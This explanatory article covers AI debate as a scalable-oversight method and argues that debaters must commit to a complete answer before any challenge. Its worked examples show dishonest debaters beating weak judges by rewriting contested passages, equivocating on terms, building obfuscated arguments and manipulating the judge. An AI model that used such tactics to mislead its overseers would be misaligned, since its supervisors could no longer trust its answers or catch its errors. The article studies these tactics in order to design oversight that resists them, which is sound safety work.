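# Committing to a complete answer before challenges in AI debate

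## Debates about answers too long for the judge to read

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people checking their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer a question and argue about their answers before a judge, either a human or a weaker model, who decides which debater wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks that humans cannot assess unaided. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weak checker can verify a stronger system's output.

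When an answer is too long for the judge to read in full, the judge has to reach a verdict on the whole from a few short passages. A debater who could write one of those passages after hearing the objection to it would write it to meet that objection. Irving and colleagues propose a rule that each debater must choose its complete answer at the start of the debate, before the opponent picks a part to contest.

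AI systems already produce answers of this length. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that many of the results still lacked independent verification. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A reader who samples a few pages at random will probably miss an error that small, but an opponent who has studied the whole text can point to it.

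### The debate game

In its simplest version the game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

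The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Unlike a barrister or a competitor in a school debate, each debater picks its own position, so neither has to defend a falsehood and both may argue for the same answer. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and adjusts towards whatever wins. After training, the system can stop at the second step, giving its answer without a debate.

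All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds for a given judge and kind of question, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and training will favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues regard whether it holds as an empirical question, to be answered separately for each setting.

### Why the judge is weaker than the debaters

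Debate is useful mainly when the judge cannot check the answer alone. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks by how much a human can do without help. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system can point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken, and then someone has to point out that mistake. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches something the judge can assess.

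Debate can be compared to the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on to the end and count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web article published alongside the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses who argue before a jury.

The comparison assumes that judging is easier than debating. Irving expressed doubts about this in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He described a bootstrapping problem: if the judge had to reason at a human level before anyone could train the debaters, developers would first have to align the judge, which would leave them with the problem they started with. He hoped that checking whether one statement is consistent with the next would require less ability than long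 reasoning does, but he called the matter unresolved.

Later results partly support the assumption. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines code and logic tasks in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. Debate made no difference when the critic and judge were about equally good.

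A judge can also be weaker than the debaters because it has read less. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews earlier trials and notes that when debaters could read a source text the judge could not see, debate did better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. A long answer creates a similar gap, because the judge may be able to understand any one page but not have time to read them all.

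### One line of argument in place of the whole tree

Irving and colleagues use an example about holidays to explain how a short debate can settle a large question. Asked for the best destination, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

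The full case for either destination would be a tree, with every argument branching into replies and every reply into further replies, and it would be far too large to show to anyone. The debate follows one path through the tree. Each debater picks its strongest available move at every turn, so Bob would have used a better objection from another branch if he had one. The outcome of that path is therefore evidence about the rest of the tree.

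This reasoning requires debaters to stand by their earlier statements. If Alice answers the Bali proposal with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because her answer was Alaska and Bali was enough to refute it. If debaters could change their answers, they could escape every refutation, and the judge could learn very little about the tree from a single path.

The paper makes the point precisely by replacing the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. In a debate of two moves, Alice has a winning move exactly when

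∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is a statement *x* for which *H* still decides in her favour whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never errs, and its authors present it as an analogy for human debate.

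Their example is counting the prime numbers up to some very large number *x*. Alice states the total and the count up to *x*/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the count up to the midpoint of that half, Bob again picks a side, and so on until a single number remains. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests that number for primality. For 100-bit numbers, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, but about 100 halvings are enough.

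For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. Competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered, but requiring debaters to answer everything here would bring the whole tree back into the debate. Deciding the debate on one point suits a mathematical proof, which fails if any step fails. It is less suited to a document that combines many weak pieces of evidence, because the conclusion may still hold if one paragraph is poor. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

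### Answers that are too big

The simple game assumes that questions and answers are short enough to show to the judge. Irving and colleagues relax this assumption separately for questions and for answers.

A question may come with more material than the judge can review, such as a 10-gigapixel image or the entire internet. The debaters then reveal small parts of it in their statements, for example one region of the image or a section of a web page. The revealed parts must be genuine, because debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin is never shown.

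An answer may also be too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the large-scale purchase of bonds by central banks to stimulate an economy. The debaters still choose their responses at the start of the game. They can then reveal small parts of either response during the debate, just as they can with a large question.

The debaters therefore see much more text than the judge. Each debater can read both documents in full and search the opponent's for weaknesses. The judge sees only the question, the debaters' statements and whatever parts the debaters have opened, perhaps a few paragraphs out of 200 pages. Suppose page 62 of Alice's summary gives one figure for the effect of bond purchases on interest rates and a table on page 17 gives another. Bob opens the two passages, and the judge can see the contradiction from them alone. Alice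 may argue that the figures measure different things, but she is not allowed to replace page 62.

Irving described the same arrangement in the interview with the Future of Life Institute, using a book on metaethics as the example. Each debater writes a whole book, and they debate which is better by pointing to small parts. If one debater hides a malicious argument in the middle of 300 pages, the other only has to point to it. Each debater's best opening move is therefore to write the best book it can. Irving also argued that this is more practical, because one debate covers the entire book, whereas a separate debate over every word of a 100,000-word text would take far too many resources.

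Debate reduces how much the judge must read, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formally measures that amount. In its model, the judge may read only ℓ bits in total from the question and the debaters' statements. The measure is the smallest ℓ with which an honest debater can always secure the correct verdict. The debaters write their statements turn by turn, so the model covers a judge who reads very little but does not require one long answer to stay fixed from the start.

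Enforcing that requirement takes a commitment, which is any arrangement that fixes an answer at one moment so that any part revealed later must match it. The simplest is for the software that runs the debate to store both documents and show the requested page. If a debater keeps its own document, a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, can serve as the commitment. The 2018 passage does not specify a mechanism, how many parts the debaters may reveal, or how large each part may be.

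### Warning the judge about a harmful document

Hiding most of an answer from the judge saves time. Irving and colleagues give a second reason to do it, which is that the document may be dangerous to read or act on. If Bob is misaligned, meaning that he pursues aims his developers did not intend, and has written an answer that would have bad consequences, Alice can warn the judge while most of it stays hidden. Alice still has to read the document herself to give that warning.

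Elsewhere in the paper, they discuss an AI system that manipulates its human judge through text alone. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they recommend keeping statements short enough that manipulation would take several, giving the other debater time to expose it. Showing the judge a 100-page answer in full would remove that protection, because a manipulative system could fit the whole attempt into one statement.

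Irving and colleagues say that this protection holds only if their safety claims are true. Alice must find the danger, want to report it, and convince the judge with a short extract. The zero-sum reward gives her a motive, because exposing Bob wins the game. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) nevertheless say that debate makes a strong assumption, that one of the two systems argues for the correct answer, since oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any system is trustworthy. The protection also ends with the debate. Anyone who uses the winning document will read the pages that the judge did not, and will depend on the opponent having checked them properly.

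### Fixing a short claim and fixing a complete answer

Many debate protocols make debaters commit to something in advance, but usually only to a short claim. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, the debaters argue over an image of a handwritten digit. Each first declares a label, such as "the digit is a 5", which makes lying harder because the liar cannot switch to another digit halfway through. The debaters commit only to this label, and their evidence comes from an image that neither of them created.

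Experiments with text have often followed the same pattern. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the instructions let debaters revise their arguments and sub-claims during the debate, but not their initial answer. The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) do not write an answer, since the experimenters assign each of them one of the available choices. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge must decide only whether Alice's original solution to a mathematics problem is correct, so repairing it later in the debate does not help her.

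Committing to a short claim can be enough when something else constrains the statements that follow it. In the prime-counting example, Alice supplies new counts after each of Bob's challenges, but the counts for the two halves must add up to the figure she has already given. If that figure is false, at least one of the new counts must be false too, however she divides the total. A hundred pages of prose are not constrained in this way. A debater who had committed only to the claim that quantitative easing lowered long-term interest rates could write the supporting page after seeing the objection. The judge would then be assessing a page written to answer that objection, and would learn nothing about the quality of the summary that the question asked for. When the complete answer is fixed first, the debater has to write the contested page without knowing whether anyone will read it.

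The 2018 paper gives the rule for long answers only a few sentences and does not test it. Irving and colleagues say that their experiment uses the case of a large question, and they leave the other extensions to future work. Later accounts can obscure which case was tested. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes large questions and hundred-page answers together and then refers to a toy experiment on the process, but in that experiment the large object was the image, and the answer was a single digit.

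## The logical case: what a debater gains by writing the answer after the challenge

If a judge checks only one part of an answer, a debater who writes that part after hearing the challenge can pass the check even when no correct answer exists. The two examples below are small enough for a judge to check in full without a debate, but the same reasoning applies to a 200-page answer.

### Four points and three colours

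Four points, A, B, C and D, have a line between every pair, giving six lines: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The task is to colour each point red, blue or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is impossible because, with only three colours, at least two of the four points must share a colour, and a line joins every pair.

Suppose Alice claims to have such a colouring and Bob says that none exists. The judge checks one pair that Bob chooses, and Alice wins if the two colours differ. If she hasn't written down her colouring, she can wait for his choice before picking the colours. If he names AB, she says that A is red and B is blue, and she can answer any of the other five pairs the same way. Her false claim therefore wins every time, and training on the results would teach a model to make it.

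Now suppose Alice must hand over all four colours before Bob chooses. Each of the 81 possible colourings contains a bad pair. Her best option is to use one colour twice and the other two once each, which leaves exactly one bad pair. Bob reads the colouring, names that pair and wins. Without Bob's help, a judge who picked one of the six pairs at random would find the bad pair with probability 1/6.

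| Arrangement | Alice's best chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Alice chooses colours after hearing the pair | 1 |
| Alice fixes the colouring, and the judge picks a pair at random | 5/6 |
| Alice fixes the colouring, and Bob reads it and picks a pair | 0 |

The difference between the last two rows grows with the size of the answer. If a fixed answer contains 10,000 pairs and one is bad, a random check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, while an opponent who has read everything still needs only one challenge to expose it.

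The judge could instead ask several questions and record the replies. With four points, this takes three questions. Alice names all four colours when she answers about AB and CD, and the third question exposes the bad pair. In a long document, however, the judge will never ask about most pages, so Alice can still invent nearly all of it.

### Four projects and 10 million

Suppose a plan must give at least 3 million to each of four projects (a clinic, a school, a bridge and a library) and spend no more than 10 million in total. Four projects at 3 million each cost 12 million, so no plan can meet both requirements. Alice says she has a plan that does. The judge will read either the chapter on one project or a summary table of spending by year.

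If Alice has not fixed her plan, she can pass either test:

- Bob contests the clinic. Alice produces a chapter that gives the clinic 3 million. It belongs to a plan in which every project receives 3 million and the total is 12 million, but the judge does not see the total. She can do the same for the school, the bridge or the library.
- Bob contests the total. Alice produces a table showing 2.5 million a year for four years, which adds up to 10 million. It belongs to a plan in which each project receives 2.5 million, but the judge does not see the chapters.

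Each reply is reasonable on its own and comes from a workable plan, but the judge cannot tell that the two replies come from different plans.

Once Alice has to commit to one plan, Bob can always find a challenge that defeats it. If every project receives 3 million, he contests the total. If the total is 10 million, at least one project receives 2.5 million or less, and he shows the judge that project's chapter. Alice might write a contradictory document, with 3 million in every chapter and a table that adds up to 10 million. Bob then has to show the judge the four chapter figures and the table's total, and the judge has to do one addition. One excerpt would not reveal the contradiction, so the debate must let the opponent show several passages together.

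### The order of the quantifiers

Write V(x, y) = 1 when answer *x* survives challenge *y*. The two arrangements test different statements:

∃x ∀y V(x, y) = 1: there is an answer that survives every challenge.

∀y ∃x V(x, y) = 1: for every challenge there is a reply that survives.

If the first statement is true, so is the second, because the same answer can serve as the reply to every challenge. But the second can be true when the first is false, as in the colouring example. The judge wants to know whether the first is true, but an uncommitted debater only has to satisfy the second.

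Alice's commitment also changes Bob's task. If no answer survives every challenge, then every answer has a challenge that defeats it, and Bob can look for that challenge once he sees the answer. The formal definition in *Debate is efficient with your time* relies on the same rule of logic to ensure exactly one side can force a win. If Alice did not commit, Bob would need a single challenge that no possible answer could meet. The colouring problem has no such challenge, even though Alice's claim is false.

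In the holiday debate, suppose the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names one, Bob names a rival, and Alice wins if hers is at least as good. Only the best destination is at least as good as every rival, so Alice has to start with it. If she may change her answer after Bob has named his, she can always win, if necessary by naming Bob's own choice.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, derive a related result for a simplified debate. Two debaters take turns revealing facts, one trying to raise the judge's estimate and the other to lower it. For any payoff φ,

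max_x min_y φ(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x φ(x, y),

so a debater does at least as well by moving second. Kovařík and Carey suggest a practical test based on this: if reversing the order of argument changes the debaters' rewards a great deal, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In the colouring game, reversing the order takes Alice from certain defeat to certain victory. They also note that designers can remove an unfair advantage between speakers by randomising the order or having both speak at once. Randomising would not be enough between an answer and a challenge to it. If Alice coloured the points last in half of the debates, her false claim would win half of them.

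In a debate of many turns, the rule still lets Alice make new arguments in reply to Bob, but they must be about an answer she has already given. Some protocols fix the answer in stages. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Alice first gives a one-bit answer to the main problem, then answers smaller problems at each later level. Her smaller answers must combine to give the answer she claimed in the previous round, or she loses immediately. This ties her new answers to the earlier one, as in the prime-counting example.

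### Changing the text and changing what it means

After-the-fact change means altering or inventing part of an answer once the challenge is known, as Alice does in both examples. Equivocation means keeping the same words but using them in two incompatible senses. Suppose the plan is fixed and states that every project "receives" 3 million. When Bob contests the clinic's 3 million, Alice says "receives" includes money pledged for later years. When he contests the total, she says it includes only money paid out so far.

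*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, describes the general pattern. A debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. X has one meaning that is true but does not imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first meaning if the opponent attacks X, and the second if the opponent attacks the step from X to Y.

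Equivocation gives a debater the same kind of advantage as rewriting, because the debater chooses what the words mean after hearing the challenge. Fixing the text prevents rewriting, but it prevents equivocation only where the text makes the meaning clear. If page 3 of the plan defines "receives" as money paid within four years, Bob can hold Alice to that definition. He can also look for a passage that makes sense only under the other meaning. Alice wrote both passages without knowing which he would contest, so she could not adjust one to suit the other.

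The rule helps Bob much less when the text leaves both meanings open, which happened often in trials with human debaters. Barnes and colleagues considered several stricter formats, including precommitment, and report that dishonest debaters could still interpret a claim in whatever way suited the current stage of the argument. The judge cannot simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters write ambiguous sentences too.

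### Four conditions

Bob wins both examples only if the arrangement meets four conditions:

1. The answer is complete.
2. The debater fixes it before learning what the challenge will be.
3. The opponent can read all of it.
4. The judge sees faithful excerpts.

An incomplete answer can defeat the rule even if Alice cannot change anything she has written. Suppose she commits to red for A, blue for B and green for C, and offers to supply the colour of D on request. The pairs AB, AC and BC are already good. If Bob contests AD, she makes D blue. If he contests BD or CD, she makes it red. Leaving out one colour therefore lets her pass any of the six possible challenges. In a report, phrases such as "details on request" or "a full breakdown will follow" have the same effect, so the judge has to treat any support missing from the text as nonexistent. Alice cannot foresee every objection, so she may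 still explain afterwards why two figures differ, but she may not add a figure on which her answer depends.

A reader proposed nearly this procedure in a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post *Debate update*. Each debater would first write a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, and both would then quote short passages from the other's text. If one debater called a passage unsupported, the other would have to point to the supporting sentences. Someone replied that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it covers only arguments short enough to write down in full. Theorems about judges who read a few places in a fixed answer extend the idea to answers of exponential length.

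The timing condition is about what the debater knows when writing. If Alice learns in advance that Bob will contest the clinic, she can submit a complete plan that gives 3 million each to the clinic, the school and the bridge and 1 million to the library, and the clinic's chapter will pass. A dated copy of the plan would not reveal that she knew. Committing to pages one by one as the judge asks for them is not enough either. Guan and colleagues point out that a system asked only for the parts the checker wants to read "could answer adaptively", taking the first question into account in its second reply.

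An opponent who cannot read the whole answer has to guess where to look. If one page of a 200-page report contradicts one other, a judge who picks two pages at random has a 1 in 19,900 chance of finding the contradiction. An opponent with only an abstract and a table of contents would do a little better at most. Alice may also try to withhold parts of her answer from Bob on grounds of length or confidentiality. If she succeeds, Bob cannot check those parts for contradictions, just as he could not if she had not written them.

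Even an opponent who reads everything may not recognise the error. Barnes and Christiano show how a debater can write an argument that hides one. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can confirm or rule out, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, giving four claims, one of them false. Ten rounds of splitting in all give 1,024 claims, still with only one false. An opponent who has read every line and knows that F is false can still only guess which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it when they wrote. Committing to the answer does not help here, because the debater gains nothing by changing the text.

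Faithful excerpts matter because the judge sees nothing else. If Alice could show a forged page 60, she would be writing the answer after the challenge again. An accurate excerpt can also mislead. Suppose Bob opens a line of the plan that reads "Clinic: 2 million". The line comes from a table headed "First year", and the next table gives the clinic another million. Alice must be able to open the heading and the second table, which uses up some of the limited amount the judge can read.

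Barnes and colleagues' format deals with part of this problem. Debaters can refer back to earlier text by number, and the judge can trust that the quoted words match the original. But Barnes and colleagues also warn that separating a small piece of an argument from the text around it is likely to introduce a lot of ambiguity. A format that guarantees exact wording therefore also has to let the other side show the surrounding passage.

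### An honest slip on page 60

The rule penalizes honest debaters who make mistakes. Suppose Alice has written a sound 100-page summary of quantitative easing, but on page 60 she says that one round of bond purchases lowered interest rates by 1.2 percentage points, when her own table gives 0.12. Bob opens both passages. Alice could correct the mistake in a few seconds, but the rule forbids it, and one refuted point can decide the debate.

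Such slips would be common. An author who gets each page right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, has a 37 per cent chance of writing 100 pages without an error. If any error loses the debate, training will favour short, vague answers with fewer figures to get wrong.

Irving and colleagues accept that their ban on switching answers is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. They defend it on the grounds that they are interested in the end point of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. This defence is reasonable for a one-word answer such as "Alaska", but less convincing for a long document, since even a very capable author may mistype a figure. Kovařík and Carey argue that holding debaters to their commitments should usually favour the one who describes the world accurately, because that debater's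 claims will be consistent with one another. This works against a liar, whose claims have to fit a growing number of facts, but an honest debater's accidental error is also inconsistent with the facts.

One reply is to count only errors that matter to the conclusion. Bob would have to show that page 60 is wrong and also that the summary's conclusion depends on it. This changes nothing in the colouring problem, where every bad pair matters. The summary's conclusion, however, may rest on a dozen studies and still hold without one of them.

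Guan and colleagues study a precise version of this property, calling a computation ε-robust on an input if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it relies on are changed. A wrong output then requires more than that fraction of wrong answers, so the checker can find one by sampling a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. If more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one error more than 95 per cent of the time. If only one answer in 10,000 is wrong, they will find it about 3 per cent of the time. A robust answer can therefore tolerate honest slips, and random checks can protect it without an opponent who reads all of it.

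The drawback is that somebody has to establish what the conclusion depends on. The judge has read only a few paragraphs and may be unable to tell whether page 60 matters. Alice can call every error Bob finds immaterial, and several errors that are harmless one at a time may be fatal together. Many arguments are not robust, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are either small enough or robust enough to verify in this way. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also works better when the result is less sensitive to mistakes. It catches a wrong answer with probability ρ^(−d), where *d* is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the result is to errors in the smaller answers. With ten levels, the chance of catching it in one run is about one in 1,000 if ρ is 2 and one in 59,000 if ρ is 3.

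Another reply is to treat a correction as a concession on that point. In Barnes and colleagues' format, a debater can challenge an objection or cede it. A ceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument, and the debate continues on one of the objections still in dispute. Alice could cede the error on page 60 and then defend the rest of the summary.

A concession should remove the faulty claim without letting Alice replace it. If she concedes that the clinic receives only 2.5 million and adds that it will now receive 3 million, with the difference coming from the school, she has written a new plan after the challenge. Striking out the clinic's figure leaves a plan that fails its requirements, which is the right result. In the summary, however, the same restriction keeps her from supplying a true and useful figure because of a misplaced decimal point.

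The rules could instead let Alice submit a corrected document and face a new challenge to all of it. This would not make a false claim defensible, since each of the 81 colourings would fail in turn. But Bob would have to reread the whole document each time, and Alice would have a reason to submit careless drafts and let him find the errors.

Irving and colleagues consider a version of debate that would make concessions easier. A different pair of agents would make the statements at each step, with a separate reward for each pair, so the agent speaking at step seven would have no reason to defend an unintentional misstatement made at step two. But the judge would have to assess individual statements in the middle of a debate, which Irving and colleagues note may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

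Debaters could also state how confident they are in each point, as Irving and colleagues propose for arguments built from weak evidence. Barnes and Christiano found that this fails if the claim that looks more accurate wins. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true and a dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the honest estimate is right, the exaggeration looks better 98 times in 100. Their solution is to penalise confident errors heavily and train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their number of wins. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater falls behind by about 0.02 points each time the claim is true but gains about 5.3 points each time it is false, so comes out well ahead over 100 claims. The judge can then no longer decide the debate just by checking whether one side has exposed an error. Debaters also have to state how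 their uncertainties are related, because two claims can each have a 50 per cent chance of being true even when they cannot both be true.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater splits a problem into *q* smaller problems and answers them all, and the opponent states how likely each answer is to be wrong. If one answer is wrong and neither debater can tell which, the opponent gives each a 1/*q* chance of being wrong, or 1 per cent if there are 100 answers, and does not have to pick one to attack.

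Similarly, an honest author who expects about one slip in 100 pages can state 99 per cent confidence in every page. Bob cannot then call the author overconfident about page 60 merely because it contains a mistake. But a dishonest author can state the same confidence after planting one false page on which the whole conclusion rests. To tell the two apart, the judge still has to find out whether the conclusion would hold without page 60.

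## Theorems about judges who read a few places in a fixed answer

A judge could check the four-point colouring without an opponent's help. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, also covers proofs so long that the judge can read almost none of them. Its theorems indicate that such a judge can settle harder problems if the author must fix the whole proof before questioning starts than if the author may adapt each reply to the judge's questions so far.

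### Adaptive provers and fixed proofs

In these theorems, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time and can make random choices. The prover, who writes the proof, has unlimited computing power and may lie. The judge must accept true claims from an honest prover and, with high probability, reject false claims whatever the prover does.

In an interactive proof, the judge exchanges messages with one prover, who can base each reply on all the earlier questions. IP is the class of problems that a judge can settle this way. In 1992, Adi Shamir published the theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that these are exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The class cannot be larger because a computer can find the prover's best replies by exploring the possible conversations one at a time, which is slow but takes little memory.

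If the prover must instead write the proof down before the judge asks anything, each entry stays the same whatever else the judge reads. The proof may be exponentially long, and the judge picks a few places to read. Proofs checked this way are called probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs. They let the judge settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

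A judge can get the same effect by questioning two provers who cannot communicate. The judge asks one prover for several entries and the other for only one of them. The second prover does not know which other entries the judge requested from the first, so if the first prover's entry depends on the other questions, the two replies will sometimes disagree. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that the problems a judge can check with two separated provers are also exactly those in NEXP.

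Fixing the proof doesn't hurt an honest prover, since the same true proof answers every question. A dishonest prover can no longer adapt its answers to the questions, so the judge can rely on more of what the prover claims. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger, although nobody has proved this.

Without an opponent's help, a judge who reads a few random places in a proof will probably miss a single wrong line. The PCP theorem of the 1990s shows how to encode proofs so that any false proof is wrong in many places. A judge then has a fair chance of catching a false solution by reading three random bits of its encoding, for any problem whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time.

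The encoding works only if the judge has the exact rules for checking a solution, written as a program. Human judgement can't be written this way. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but nobody can write out how the person decides. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false for computations that may consult a black box of this kind. They solve this by making two provers compete. An opponent who has found the wrong line can point to it, so the text doesn't need an encoding that spreads the error across it.

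### A graph too large to write down

The colouring game from the four-point example also works on a graph of exponential size. Each point has a name of *n* bits, and a small circuit *C* takes two names and outputs 1 if a line joins those points. With *n* = 100 the graph has about 10³⁰ points, yet a description of the circuit may fit on a few pages. The question is again whether three colours are enough. This problem is NEXP-complete, meaning a computer can quickly translate any problem in NEXP into a question of this form. A debate that can settle these colouring questions can therefore settle any problem in NEXP.

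The debate has four steps:

1. Alice commits to a colour χ(u) for every point *u*.
2. Bob names two points, *u* and *v*.
3. The judge runs *C*(u, v) to confirm that a line joins them. If none does, Bob loses.
4. The judge opens the two entries χ(u) and χ(v). Alice wins if the colours differ.

If a valid colouring exists, Alice commits to it and no challenge can defeat her. If none exists, every colouring she could commit to has at least one line whose ends share a colour, and Bob names it. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when

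∃χ ∀u, v: C(u, v) = 1 ⇒ χ(u) ≠ χ(v).

In the PSPACE result for the original debate game, each quantifier ranges over statements short enough for the judge to read. Here the class is larger because ∃χ ranges over tables with 2ⁿ entries. The judge still handles only two 100-bit names and two colours.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, states the general result in a 2025 sketch of how debate might support a safety case. With optimal play and unlimited computing power, debaters can settle any question in NEXP before a polynomial-time judge, provided the rules include cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that does not know which part is in dispute. The copy replaces the written table, which would be impossible to store with 10³⁰ colours.

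### One step of a contract

The graph theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead require the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent without that limit. They call their protocols doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less.

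Their motivating example is a language model that drafts laws or contracts. Small errors in such texts can be expensive, and the paper cites a report of a misplaced comma that cost the US government 38.4 million dollars. Every passage therefore has to be right, and only people can judge whether it is. Paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would cost far too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want a human rater to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

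In these theorems, the task is a set of instructions that a machine *M* carries out in *T* steps. At some steps *M* asks a human a yes-or-no question of up to *l* bits. The human is at first assumed to answer the same question the same way every time. The transcript lists the bit that *M* writes at each step, and the last bit is its final answer. Checking one step requires only the earlier bits that *M* read at that step, which is a few bits for an ordinary step and at most about *l* for a question to the human.

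Alice first writes out the whole transcript. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier bits it depends on. The judge reads those bits and repeats that step, asking a human if the step calls for it. Alice wins if the result matches what she wrote. In a debate about a contract, Bob might name the step where Alice decided that clause 14 agrees with the definition in clause 2, and the human would read those two clauses.

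Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a protocol in which Alice never writes out the transcript. She states what the machine's memory contains halfway through the computation, and Bob says whether the error lies before or after that point. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains, much as in the prime-counting example. In the table, *S* is the amount of memory that *M* uses, and O(…) leaves out constant factors.

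| Protocol | What Alice fixes before Bob chooses | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving (Theorem 5.1) | One midpoint in each round | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Whole transcript (Theorem 5.3) | All *T* steps | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |

A computation might take a million steps, use 100,000 bits of memory and have questions that are 1,000 bits long. Ignoring constants, the judge then handles about 2 million bits under the halving protocol and about 20,000 bits when Alice writes the whole transcript first. In both cases, the number of questions to a human does not grow with the length of the computation.

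During training, the debaters predict what a human would say at each step, and real people answer only the judge's questions. After training, no human takes part, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Where the proofs depend on the order of moves

The proof for the whole transcript depends on every false "yes" transcript containing a wrong step. Suppose the true answer is "no" and Alice's transcript ends in "yes". If each of her steps followed correctly from the bits before it, her transcript would match the true one and end in "no", so at least one step must be wrong. Bob can find one by running *M* himself and comparing the results with Alice's. At the first place where they differ, all the earlier bits agree, so Alice's bit does not follow from them.

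This argument assumes that the whole transcript is fixed before Bob speaks. If Alice could supply the bits after he named a step, she would invent earlier bits from which that step follows. Every step would pass, even though no single transcript could contain all her replies. Bob's search would also fail, because he would have no transcript to compare with his own run.

In each round of the halving protocol, Alice must likewise commit to a midpoint before Bob chooses a half. If her claim about the whole computation is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob picks a false half. If he had to choose before hearing the midpoint, Alice could make the half he chose correct and put the lie in the other. Alice can therefore give her answer in stages, as long as she commits to each stage before Bob reacts to it.

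### When the model proposes its own solution

So far Alice has followed instructions that somebody else wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where a model devises a solution and then argues for it. Their example is a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and wants the model to plan how to answer the question, justify each part of the plan and carry it out.

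Alice first fixes the plan and its justification, which together are called a witness, *w*. The machine *M* now checks that every part of the plan is clearly justified, then executes the plan. Alice and Bob debate the transcript of *M* as before, with *w* as part of the input. If no acceptable solution exists, *M* rejects every *w*, so any transcript ending in acceptance contains a wrong step.

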